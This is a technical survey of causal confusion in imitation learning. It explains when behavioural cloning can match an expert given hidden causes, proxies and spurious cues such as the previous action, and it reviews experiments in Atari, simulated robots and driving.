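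Passing the test is necessary only for a policy that must work in every model with the given diagram. An engineer also has the recorded data, and Zhang and colleagues show that these data can sometimes make imitation possible even when no set of inputs passes. A clone whose inputs fail the test may therefore still succeed, but without a guarantee.

Adding a sensor can restore the guarantee that imitation will match the expert when more demonstrations recorded with the existing sensors can't. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner that has cameras but no microphone. In the paper's model, the horn depends only on the traffic in front, behind and to the side, so a learner with all three views can work out what the driver heard and earn the full reward. Without the side camera,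 every policy earns a reward of 0.5.

Driving and robotics tasks also involve many actions in a row, and Kumor and colleagues show that checking each action separately isn't enough. Their counterexample has two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂, and two actions. The expert sets X₁ = U₁, then sees Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂ and sets X₂ = Z. The reward is ¬(X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₂). With the expert's actions, each coin appears twice inside the parentheses and cancels out, so the reward is always 1.

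The learner can copy X₂ exactly because it sees Z. It can also choose X₁ with the right frequencies by tossing a coin. But the coin is independent of U₁, so the terms no longer cancel and the average reward falls to 0.5. No policy can match the expert in this diagram, even though it satisfies the older sequential backdoor criterion, which researchers use to compute the effects of a series of actions.

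Kumor and colleagues' version, the sequential π-backdoor, works backwards from the last action. At each action Xᵢ, it uses a diagram G′ᵢ in which the learner has already replaced the expert at all later actions, each with its own chosen inputs. The chosen inputs Zᵢ must then meet one of two conditions:

(Xᵢ ⊥ Y | Zᵢ) in G′ᵢ without arrows out of Xᵢ, or Xᵢ has no directed path to Y in G′ᵢ

The alternative condition covers early mistakes that later actions make harmless. Suppose a driver drifts within a lane because of something the camera missed, then corrects the steering using only the lane markings. If the outcome depends only on the car's position after the correction, the learner needn't reproduce the drift. Kumor and colleagues prove that this criterion is also necessary and sufficient.

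### Why recordings cannot rule out a hidden cause

Both criteria need a causal diagram, and a general theorem about causal models limits how far that diagram can be read off recordings, however many there are. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022) sorts questions into three layers. Layer 1 covers how variables are associated, P(y | x), and recordings of an expert belong to this layer. Layer 2 covers what would happen under an intervention, P(y | do(x)). Layer 3 covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives driving examples in which whether braking hard will avoid an accident is a layer 2 question, and whether hard braking prevented an accident is a layer 3 question.

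A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one, relative to a given model, if every model that matches the given model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the models in which any collapse occurs have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. The result for layers 1 and 2 is stronger, because layer 2 never collapses to layer 1. Every causal model has a counterpart that generates exactly the same recordings but implies different effects of interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion in a setting that includes infinite models.

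*On Pearl's Hierarchy* gives an example with a treatment X and a recovery Y. In one world, separate coin tosses decide who gets the treatment and who recovers, so the treatment does nothing and half the patients recover either way. In the other world, two hidden coins, U₁ and U₂, determine both treatment and recovery. Patients get the treatment when the coins match, and they recover if U₁ is 1, or if U₂ is 1 and they are treated. In both worlds, each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery occurs a quarter of the time. But treating everyone in the second world raises the recovery rate to three quarters, because patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, who previously went untreated, now recover too.

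Hidden causes can also reverse the apparent effect of an action. In another of the paper's examples, doctors prescribe a drug mostly to patients with a symptom that occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. But survival would be 25% if everyone received the drug and 40% if nobody did. The doctors' own practice results in 44% survival, so an imitator that copied their prescribing would do much better than one that concluded from the records that the drug was good for everybody.

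The theorem implies that, without assumptions about the model beyond what the data show, recordings cannot establish that no hidden cause is at work. Its proof shows that whenever the recorded variables depend on one another, the same data also fit a world in which a single hidden variable drives them all and none of them affects any other. The guarantee for cloning when the learner sees everything the expert sees therefore depends on knowledge from outside the dataset, such as a list of what the driver could see and hear. The theorem doesn't make causal inference impossible, and Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Nor does it imply that cloning fails, since a performance can be imitable without being identifiable.

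### When the learner's own history gives the secret away

In the motorway model, a fresh coin toss decides the tail light each time, so the past doesn't help predict it. Hidden information often lasts longer. A passenger's destination, for example, stays the same for the whole trip, and a driver who doesn't know it could infer it from the passenger's reactions. Giving the learner its history should help in such cases, but a clone can misinterpret its own history so badly that it never uses the clues.

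*Shaking the foundations* isolates the error in a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The learner studies recordings of the game that don't include this information. In the recordings, the opened box always holds the prize, so the learner correctly predicts a prize with probability 1 after seeing a box opened. When the learner plays, it opens a box at random and makes the same prediction, although the true chance is one half. Treating the choice as an intervention corrects this, because P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) is still one half.

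A longer version of the game, the causal bandit, has K arms, one of which is correct for the whole episode. After each pull, the player gets a positive signal if the arm was correct and a negative one if not, but noise flips the signal with probability e. The expert knows the correct arm but sometimes slips and pulls another. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses this game to compare learners that get the full history of pulls and signals.

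Let c be the correct arm, aᵢ the arm pulled at step i, and oᵢ the signal that followed. If the expert pulled the arms, the probability of a history is the prior probability of c, multiplied at each step by the expert's chance of choosing aᵢ and the chance of getting signal oᵢ. Bayes' rule then gives the off-policy posterior:

p_off(c | history) ∝ p(c) × Π π_E(aᵢ | c) × P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

If the learner pulled the arms, its choices could depend only on earlier pulls and signals. The chance of each choice was therefore the same whatever c was, so it cancels out, leaving the on-policy posterior:

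p_on(c | history) ∝ p(c) × Π P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

The two differ only in the factor π_E(aᵢ | c). Including it is correct for the recordings, where a pull is evidence of what the expert knew, but once the learner is playing, it means treating the learner's own guesses as if they were the expert's choices.

With five arms and an expert who slips 10% of the time, the expert pulls the correct arm with probability 0.9 and each wrong arm with probability 0.025. Every pull of an arm therefore multiplies the odds on that arm, compared with any other, by 0.9 / 0.025 = 36. A negative signal multiplies them by e / (1 − e), which is 1/4 when e is 0.2 and 1/99 when e is 0.01. Suppose the learner starts on a wrong arm and gets nothing but negative signals. The odds on that arm against any one untried arm then develop as follows:

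| Pulls of the wrong arm | Off-policy, e = 0.2 | Off-policy, e = 0.01 | On-policy, e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 81 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 729 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

At 20% noise, the off-policy learner becomes more confident in the wrong arm each time the feedback marks that arm as wrong. It may switch once or twice early on, while the odds are still modest, but it stops switching after a few repeats. At 1% noise, the negative feedback outweighs the repeats and the learner recovers. The break-even point is about 2.3% noise, allowing for an occasional false positive, so a small change in the feedback can determine whether the learner ever finds the right arm.

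A better expert makes the problem worse. If the expert makes a mistake 1% of the time, each repeat multiplies the odds by 396, and the break-even noise drops to about 0.25%. If the expert makes a mistake half the time, the factor is only 4, and the learner can recover with noise up to about 13%. Swamy and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments. They connect it to the ratio that Spencer and colleagues use to measure covariate shift, because an expert who makes more mistakes visits more of the histories that the learner will produce.

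Cloning fails here because the learner can't see c, so no policy available to it is the expert's policy. More recordings don't help, because cloning trains the learner to predict what the expert would do next after a given history, and the off-policy posterior is already the exact answer. A flexible network with unlimited recordings would converge on it. Every finite history has some chance of appearing in the recordings, since the expert sometimes slips and the signals are sometimes wrong, so the failure isn't due to a lack of coverage.

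Swamy and colleagues ran the five-armed game for 2,000 steps, with 100 trials at each combination of expert error and signal noise. The on-policy learner matched the expert at every noise level except exactly 50%, where the signals carry no information. The off-policy learner showed sharp phase transitions, matching the expert at some settings and failing at others very close to them. At one failing setting, it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it, so even after 2,000 steps of feedback it was right in one episode out of five.

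They also prove bounds on the average reward that a learner loses per step in very long episodes. For on-policy methods that match the expert's actions, the loss is at most the error that remains late in the episode, multiplied by the most reward the expert could lose in recovering from one mistake. The bound for cloning adds up the errors from the whole episode, including those made before the learner could have identified the hidden context. On some problems the loss is about as large as this bound, even though the clone's error on the expert's histories falls to zero. The favourable result for on-policy methods requires that the history eventually reveal the hidden context and that early mistakes be recoverable, which may not be true for a driver who has to guess which side of the road to use.

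The same pattern appeared in continuous control. Swamy and colleagues changed HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, so that it had to run at a target speed. The expert knew the target, but the learner saw only whether it was above or below it. In a version of the four-legged Ant task, the learner was told the target speed only at step 200. Giving a clone the last five steps of history lowered its average performance. DAgger, which has the expert label states that the learner reaches, had no comparable drop and eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it. The averages are consistent with the bandit calculation, though they come from only four runs per method.

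Conditioning a policy on its history is harmless if the current observation already reveals the hidden context. *Shaking the foundations* notes that this is common in rich environments, which limits the problem. For example, a network that receives images of snow on the road doesn't need to infer winter from its own cautious driving.

### Using past states to cancel out the wind

On-policy data solve the bandit, but many teams have only a fixed set of recordings. They can still recover the expert's policy if they assume more about the hidden cause. One such assumption applies when noise disturbs the expert's recorded actions over several steps. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot trying to fly a quadcopter straight on a windy day. A gust pushes the craft left and is still blowing at the next step,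 so the recordings show a craft that is left of the line and moving further left. A clone can learn this drift as if the pilot had intended it.

A linear example gives the size of the error. Let s be the craft's distance from the line, and suppose the pilot tries to correct half of it at each step. Each gust u affects the action at its own step and the next:

aₜ = −0.5 sₜ + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ

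If the gusts are independent with variance 1, the variance of s settles at 4. The gust uₜ₋₁ affects both the position sₜ and the action aₜ, so sₜ has a covariance of 1 with the noise in aₜ. Ordinary regression of action on position therefore converges to −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25. The clone corrects only half as strongly as the pilot intended, and adding more flights does not change this limit.

The remedy, which comes from econometrics, is to use an instrument, a variable that affects the input but has no connection with the hidden noise. The previous position sₜ₋₁ qualifies because it helps determine the current position but came before the gusts that disturb the current action. Dividing the covariance of sₜ₋₁ with aₜ by its covariance with sₜ gives −1.5 / 3 = −0.5, the pilot's true correction. In general, Swamy and colleagues look for a policy whose average prediction matches the average recorded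 action for every value of the instrument. One of their algorithms, DoubIL, can use a simulator to generate fresh current states from past ones, while ResiduIL uses only recordings. Both compared favourably with cloning on simulated control tasks.

A valid instrument must be independent of the hidden noise, affect the action only through the current state, and predict the current state. Engineers can check the last condition in the recordings, but the other two involve the noise, which nobody recorded. If the gusts lasted one step longer, sₜ₋₁ would share a gust with the current action and the estimate would again be biased. Swamy and colleagues derive a test for correlated noise in a dataset, which is a useful warning but doesn't establish that all three conditions hold.

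The method also assumes that the noise adds to the action. Without this assumption, the recordings give only upper and lower bounds on the expert's response. The assumption lets the method succeed when the backdoor criterion fails, because that criterion requires a policy that works in every model with the same diagram, including models where wind and intention combine in more complicated ways than addition.

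Unlike the brake light, the wind is a true confounder, because it affects both the recorded state and the recorded action but appears in neither the pilot's policy nor the data. Swamy and colleagues draw this contrast themselves and agree with Spencer and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with theirs.

### Secrets and noise together

A demonstrator may have private information and also be affected by disturbances that nobody sees. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline pricing. The staff who set profit margins know about seasonal demand and coming events, which the dataset omits. The recorded prices also move with operating costs that the staff don't know when they choose the margin. A good imitator should infer the season from past prices but ignore the changes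 in costs.

Shao and colleagues handle both by using older history as the instrument. They assume that the noise is additive and that disturbances k steps apart are independent. If hₜ is the history up to step t, the learned policy π must satisfy

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

The DML-IL algorithm trains a model to generate the next k steps from the older history, then fits the policy to these generated histories to keep the recorded noise out of the fit. Over an episode of T steps, the policy's loss relative to the expert is at most T²(cεν + 2δ). The learning error ε can fall with more data. The term ν measures how weak the instrument is, and c measures how strongly the noise disturbs the policy in use. The term δ measures how much of the expert's private information can't be inferred from the history, and it doesn't shrink with more recordings. With T = 100 and δ = 0.001, the δ term adds 20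 to the bound.

Shao and colleagues trained each method on 40 trajectories of 500 steps, in the pricing task and in modified versions of Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. DML-IL did best overall. In the pricing task, cloning performed about as well as acting at random, and giving the clone its history made little difference because the history contained the uncorrected noise. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but couldn't infer the season. As k rose from 1 to 20, the older history predicted less about the present, and DML-IL's advantage in the pricing task nearly disappeared.

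A team therefore has to choose k without knowing how long the disturbances last. If k is too small, some of the noise stays in the instrument, and if it is too large, the instrument becomes weak. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the true value generally can't be verified from data, although independence tests can cast doubt on a particular choice. They also warn that their method doesn't suit every field, singling out healthcare, where hidden causes often act in non-linear ways.

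### Noisy measurements as proxies

The learner may have only a noisy measurement of what the expert relied on. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* considers drivers who adjust their braking to the road's grip, while the learner gets only rough signs of grip, such as wheel slip. The paper shows that when conditions change between training and use, cloning can be biased whether or not the learner uses these noisy measurements, and that the bias persists as the dataset grows.

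Suppose 20% of recorded frames come from icy roads, and drivers go slowly in 80% of the icy frames but only 5% of the dry ones. Then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80%, of the slow frames come from icy roads. If drivers brake gently on ice and firmly otherwise, a clone that sees only speed will brake gently whenever the car is slow. This is a reasonable guess on the roads where the frames were recorded, but in a town with a low speed limit and no ice, low speed is a spurious cue for gentle braking. If someone had set the speed to slow regardless of the road, drivers would have braked gently only 20% of the time, which is the share of frames from icy roads.

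The paper's method, CausIL, aims for the action that the expert would most often choose if someone set the current state. It treats the previous state and the noisy measurement as two proxies for the hidden condition. For variables with a few possible values, and for each current state s, the calculation is a product of matrices:

P(action | do(s)) = P(A | Z, s) × P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ × P(W)

A is the action, Z is the previous state and W is the measurement. The inverse matrix corrects for noise in the measurement, so the result averages over hidden conditions as they occur in the whole population, not just among cases where the state was s.

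This only works if both proxies carry enough information about the hidden condition. With three kinds of road surface, for example, the measurement and the previous state each need at least three distinct values, and the matrix relating them must have rank three. An engineer can estimate that rank from the recordings but has to know how many hidden conditions there are. For continuous variables, the corresponding assumptions are completeness and the existence of a bridge function linking the measurement to the action. The method also assumes that each state can occur under every hidden condition, and that once the hidden condition is known, nothing else links the state that occurred to the action the expert would have chosen. An engineer can't confirm either assumption directly from the recordings, because both refer to the hidden condition.

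CausIL is also limited to learning a policy that depends only on the current state, so the policy chooses the most common action across all road surfaces and can't brake gently only when there is ice. According to the paper, cloning with the measurement is a sensible choice when nothing changes between training and use. In a test based on intensive-care records, CausIL had lower imitation error than cloning under changed conditions. The test used real vital signs, treated the blood lactate level as the hidden condition, and replaced the doctors' decisions with a simulated rule. It shows that the estimator can work on realistic patient data when its assumptions about the expert hold, but real doctors may not satisfy those assumptions.

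### Causal diagrams for long tasks

The sequential π-backdoor does not assume additive noise or good proxies, but it needs a causal diagram, and the calculation becomes impractical over thousands of steps. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* shortens the calculation by assuming that no causal influence reaches back more than k steps and that the same causal structure repeats throughout the episode. Inputs that work for a short stretch then work for the whole task, so the learner needs only a sliding window of recent history.

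In the paper's main example, an ant-like robot must navigate a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass, whose reading depends on both the robot's direction and the wind. The reading affects nothing else, but using it as an input creates a link between the expert's turns and the wind, and the wind also affects the outcome. If the recordings contain mostly easterly gusts, the learner may associate a certain reading with turning right and then hit a wall when the wind changes. According to the diagram, the learner should leave out the compass. The robot's direction remains hidden, so the learner then approximates the expert but is not guaranteed to match it.

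The paper tests this with the ant and with a humanoid robot whose vibration sensor picks up ground tremors. Causal cloning uses the recordings alone. Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn also practise in the environment, though they don't ask the expert anything further. The table gives success rates in per cent after the wind or tremors changed:

| Maze | Expert | Cloning on all inputs | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
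|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

In the ant mazes, the cloned policy never reaches the goal when it has the compass, but reaches it fairly often without it. Causal cloning does worse as the task gets longer, because small errors still carry the robot away from the recorded routes. Results from the large humanoid maze are inconclusive, since even the expert rarely succeeds and the differences between the cloning methods are within the margin of error.

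The researchers built these simulators, so they knew the diagrams. An engineer with a real robot would have to draw one from what they know about its sensors and surroundings. Data can rule out some diagrams but can't identify the right one. Test runs under the original conditions wouldn't identify it either. While the wind still followed the pattern in the demonstrations, the versions of GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn that used the compass earned about as much reward as the versions without it, and sometimes more.

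## Simulator experiments with a known spurious cue

Researchers who control the simulator can also add a spurious cue to the learner's input and change nothing else. If the policy then does worse, the cue is the cause. De Haan and colleagues ran this experiment on MountainCar, Hopper and three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown).

### The previous action as an extra input

The cue in all five tasks is the previous action, which corresponds to the brake light. In MountainCar and Hopper, the input is a short list of numbers, and de Haan and colleagues add the previous action to it. The control policy gets random noise instead of the previous action, so both inputs have the same length. In the Atari games, they print a digit for the previous action on the image, while the control policy gets the plain image. Both policies have the same architecture and train on the same demonstrations, which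 come from an expert that learned the task by reinforcement learning.

The comparison was repeated with demonstration sets of different sizes, using five runs for each. Every policy reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the sets grew, the control policy's reward approached the expert's. The policy with the cue either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward or never reached it.

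All the added demonstrations came from the same expert doing the same task, so these curves show only the effect of more samples from the same situations. The results where the policy with the cue catches up fit the theory for a learner that sees everything the expert sees. In the other cases, the curves can't show whether a larger set would have been enough.

In Pong, the policy with the cue had the lower loss on held-out demonstrations and still earned the lower reward. An engineer choosing between the two by held-out loss would have picked the worse player. The Pong result also helps with a weakness in the Atari design. The control images have no digit at all, so perhaps the digit did its harm by cluttering the picture. But clutter wouldn't lower the held-out loss, so the network had probably read the digit and used it. (Printing a random digit on the control images would have settled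 the matter.)

### More games and human players

Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, printed the same kind of digit on the screen in 27 Atari games. In Pong, they found that the cloned policy's score did not rise and fall with its accuracy on five held-out demonstrations. Stopping training when held-out accuracy peaks, a common precaution against overfitting, therefore wouldn't have selected the policy that played best.

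They also varied the number of demonstrations from 5 to 50 on eight of the games. Cloning with random objects hidden in the image during training consistently beat plain cloning over this range, so hiding objects still helped with ten times as many demonstrations. Hiding objects also helped on the unmodified games, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the digit.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *GABRIL*. They recorded people playing 15 Atari games for 1,160 minutes in total, then trained plain cloning on each game with and without the digit, using eight training runs per version and 100 test games per run. The average score was lower with the digit in all 15 games. If the digit made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 33,000 attempts.

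The loss varied widely between games. The score fell by 64% in DemonAttack (from 734 to 263) and by 58% in Qbert, but by only 1% in Freeway, and the median loss was about 26%. In Freeway the player crosses a road, mostly by pushing forward, so repeating the last action is probably close to the right policy. A cue that nearly always agrees with the expert does little harm if it also agrees with good play. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a fixed set of recordings for each game, so their comparison shows that the cue also does harm when the demonstrators are human, but not how quickly the harm shrinks with more recorded play.

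### Copying from past observations

A policy can often infer a robot's last action by comparing two successive observations, even though camera images rarely show the action directly. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied this on six simulated robots. They gave the learner joint positions but withheld velocities, so it couldn't tell from a single observation which way a leg was swinging. The previous observation supplies the missing velocity but also reveals much of the previous action, so an engineer can't delete that input to remove the cue without also losing the velocity information.

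Wen and colleagues first measured how much the cloned policies copied their own previous actions. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, once on the expert's episodes and once on the clone's. A policy that copies its previous actions should be easier to predict than the expert, and the clones were easier to predict in all six tasks. The prediction error for the clone was less than a third of the expert's in HalfCheetah and about a fortieth in Humanoid.

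Clones whose actions were more predictable, relative to the expert's, tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. The share was 61% in HalfCheetah and 11% in Humanoid. The correlation covers six tasks and is loose, since the Ant clone earned 75% of the expert's reward although it was more predictable by this measure than the HalfCheetah clone. Poor performance could also be the cause of the predictability, because some HalfCheetah clones never started to move, and a robot that stands still for any reason has very predictable actions.

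### Removing the previous action from the network

Better evidence comes from taking the cue away. Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder E, which turns the observations into an internal code e, and a decoder F, which turns the code into an action. A third network, the adversary D, tries to recover the previous action from the code. The encoder trains to help the decoder and to frustrate the adversary:

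min over E and F, max over D: L(F(e), aₜ) + λ·KL(e) − α·L(D(e, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

L is a prediction error, so the first term is ordinary cloning and the last term rewards the encoder when the adversary predicts poorly. The middle term is an information bottleneck, which penalizes the amount of information that passes through the code, regardless of what that information is about. The weights λ and α set how much the last two terms count.

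The method depends on also giving the adversary the current action aₜ. Successive actions are so alike that a code with no information about the previous action would be nearly useless for choosing the current one. In the traffic-light example, the adversary can predict the previous action correctly at every step but one by copying the current action. The code helps it only at the switch, where the car is now accelerating but was braking a moment ago. Training therefore pushes the encoder to hide the previous action where it differs from the current one, but not to hide what the two have in common.

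Wen and colleagues checked that this worked in Hopper by training a new network to predict the previous action. Adding the code learned with the adversary to the current action did not improve the network's predictions over using the current action alone. With the plain clone's code instead, the network's error was less than a tenth as large.

The table gives average rewards over five training runs. DAgger had 1,000 expert queries (500,000 for Humanoid).

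| Task | Clone, current observation only | Clone with history | Clone with adversary and bottleneck | DAgger | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |

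In Walker2d, the plain clone with history often fell because one knee kept repeating its last movement and never bent. The remedy raised the reward from 592 to 1,296 without new demonstrations, and the robot began to walk on both legs. This closed only about 38% of the gap to the expert, while DAgger closed most of it.

Held-out error was again a misleading guide to reward. In Walker2d it rose by about two thirds while the reward doubled. In Hopper, using the adversary without the bottleneck raised the held-out error roughly tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095, while the reward rose from 293 to 683. The full method reached a reward of 1,086, and in a separate measurement its held-out error was less than twice the plain clone's, so a higher reward doesn't require a tenfold increase in error. Still, in both environments, selecting policies by held-out error would have meant rejecting the better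 one.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from removing the previous action specifically. The bottleneck alone, which does not depend on knowing which input is the cue, raised the Walker2d reward to 962 and did as well as the full method in HalfCheetah, but it reached only 473 in Hopper. Copying was evidently a large part of the problem in Hopper, while a general restriction on the network was enough in HalfCheetah.

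In the same table, adding the previous observation raised the plain clone's average reward in five of the six tasks, most of all in HalfCheetah. This is evidence against the claim that more information makes cloning worse. In Humanoid, the average reward fell by 22 points. Wen and colleagues attribute this drop to copying, but the Humanoid runs varied by far more than 22 points, so the drop needs no explanation beyond chance. It seems more likely that history both helped and hurt in these tasks, and that knowing the velocities usually helped more than copying hurt. The remedy kept the benefit while reducing the harm.

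Wen and colleagues used only one dataset size per environment: 1,000 recorded steps for Ant, HalfCheetah and Reacher, 20,000 for Hopper and Walker2d, and 200,000 for Humanoid. The copying might therefore have faded with larger sets.

### Strong results for plain cloning

Spencer and colleagues found little wrong with plain cloning on tasks that go by the same names. From 25 expert episodes, their cloned policies scored 3,258 in Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and 4,605 in HalfCheetah against 4,487. They matched the expert's perfect 500 in CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart. Adding the previous action as an input, much as de Haan and colleagues had done, changed little in several tasks. HalfCheetah went from 4,388 to 4,338 and Reacher from −4.9 to −4.5, both well within the variation between runs. (Walker2d and Ant, as described earlier, had larger drops that could still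 be noise.)

These results contradict Wen and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Spencer and colleagues let the learner see the full state, including velocities, so it could represent the expert's policy without reconstructing anything from history. They also trained for 20 million steps on the simulated robots, compared with 300,000 for Wen and colleagues. In the two-input braking model, the weight on the pedestrian kept growing with training time while the weight on the light levelled off, and something similar may have happened in these longer runs.

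Spencer and colleagues' result conflicts more sharply with that of de Haan and colleagues, because both teams added the previous action to MountainCar and only de Haan's team found harm. The expert needs about 100 steps to leave the valley, so 25 episodes give roughly 2,500 frames. That may already be enough for a well-trained network with the added cue to match one trained without it. Spencer and colleagues attribute the earlier poor results to optimisation and network design. If they are right, the harm from an added cue depends partly on how well the network is trained, and a study that trains both policies briefly will exaggerate it.

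They make a similar point about the work of Wen and colleagues. The version with a bottleneck and no adversary is still cloning, with a better choice of network, and they observe that it scores about as well as DAgger in many of the tasks. This is fair for DAgger with 100 queries, which scored 2,090 in Ant, where the bottleneck scored 2,030, and 701 in Walker2d, where the bottleneck scored 962. It isn't true in Hopper, where DAgger scored 978 and the bottleneck 473, or in Walker2d once DAgger has 1,000 queries.

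Spencer and colleagues think the standard tasks are too easy to reproduce the failures that engineers see in practice, so they don't conclude that cloning is safe on real robots. They ask for benchmarks with adjustable difficulty in which the learner can't fully represent the expert, and they want researchers to compare new methods with carefully tuned versions of both cloning and DAgger. By that standard, some papers report gains over behavioural cloning that was poorly tuned.

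### Robot policies from 2025 and 2026

Many current robot policies are diffusion policies, which generate a sequence of future actions by refining random noise over several steps. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied a version of Wen and colleagues' predictability test to diffusion policies and older regression policies, using three simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images. The regression policies, which output a single best guess, were again more predictable than the expert, while the diffusion policies were 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert.

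Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of their past actions. They train the policy to predict its past actions along with its future ones, which is nearly the reverse of using the adversary, and this improved performance on tasks that need memory. Part of the low predictability may be harmless, since a policy that chooses randomly among several good actions will look less predictable than one that always chooses the same action. Even so, the diffusion policies did worse when they received a long history, and copying can't easily explain this if the policies hardly copied their past actions.

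*BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) suggests one possible explanation. In its experiment, a simulated robot has to enter the password 1112134 on buttons that change places in every episode, so it needs to keep track of how many buttons it has pressed. The researchers knew this count, the true cause of the correct next press, exactly and trained the network to report it. This extra training made the network's count more accurate on unseen expert episodes. But on the robot's own episodes, the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

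This result is evidence against trying to fix the problem by specifying what the network should attend to. The network was given the right target but still seems to have inferred the count from incidental features of expert episodes, perhaps their timing, that change when the robot hesitates or misses a button. Mark and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and near-perfect demonstrations contain very few of them.

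They also found that predicting longer chunks helps. A policy trained to predict 50 future actions kept track of the count on its own episodes much better than one trained to predict 10. This held even when the robot carried out only 10 actions before predicting again, so the benefit came from training and not just from making fewer decisions. The previous action is a much better guide to the next action than to what the robot should be doing 50 steps later, which would make copying a less useful shortcut.

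Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, find the problem milder than earlier work had suggested. They too used camera images. In a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, with 50 demonstrations, longer histories lowered the held-out loss but also the success rate, as in Pong, although this result comes from a single training run of one network design. With a better design, the gap between short and long histories shrank as the number of demonstrations grew, and at 200 it was no longer statistically significant. They also found that the transformer-based design that Torne and colleagues used handled long histories badly, which may explain some of the earlier failures.

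They suspect overfitting, followed by a shift in the inputs once the robot acts, and they note that nobody has rigorously established causal confusion in diffusion policies. The evidence for a spurious cue is weaker here than in the Atari experiments, because a longer history adds thousands of inputs and a drop in success doesn't show which ones the policy misused.

### Cues that nobody planted

The digit is an unusually convenient cue because it always gives the previous action and appears in the same corner of every image. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their remedy in synthetic settings simpler than the real problems they had in mind. Wen and colleagues used a more realistic setup, in which the cue arose from ordinary observations, but they report that their method's improvement on image-based tasks was "not significant yet".

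Park and colleagues found one unplanted cue in the standard version of Pong, the score at the top of the screen. A cloned policy trained on ordinary images played badly when they masked the score, but one trained with the score masked played well whether or not the score was visible. Perhaps a skilled player's games are so regular that the score indicates the stage of the game and therefore the likely next move. Because the researchers could mask the score without changing the ball or paddles, this test is nearly as good as one with a planted digit.

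Evidence from driving is suggestive but inconclusive. De Haan and colleagues reprint results by Wang and co-workers (2019), who trained policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without a record of the car's past positions. Policies with the record fit held-out driving better, but their average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, with wide variation. Past positions reveal the car's previous actions, so copying those actions is a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of that information from the effect of everything else in the record.

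These experiments can't show how often real datasets contain a harmful cue, because the researchers picked the previous action expecting it to predict the next one. Benchmarks designed to catch copying, such as the driving simulator in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), have the same bias. To estimate the frequency, researchers would need to sample ordinary training sets without knowing which of them contain such a cue, and change the suspect inputs one at a time while the policy acts.

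## Dataset-size studies in driving and robot manipulation

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained the same driving network on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations from the CARLA simulator. The 10-hour version drove best in most test conditions. As the amount of data increased, so did the share of drives that failed because the car stopped and never moved again.

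### A hundred hours in one town

The network receives one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left at the next junction". It gets no past frames, so it can't read its previous action directly, but it can infer much of it from the speed. A stationary car has almost certainly been braking, and in the recordings it nearly always stays still in the next frame. Codevilla and colleagues call the resulting failure the inertia problem, which is another case of latching, with speed as the cue.

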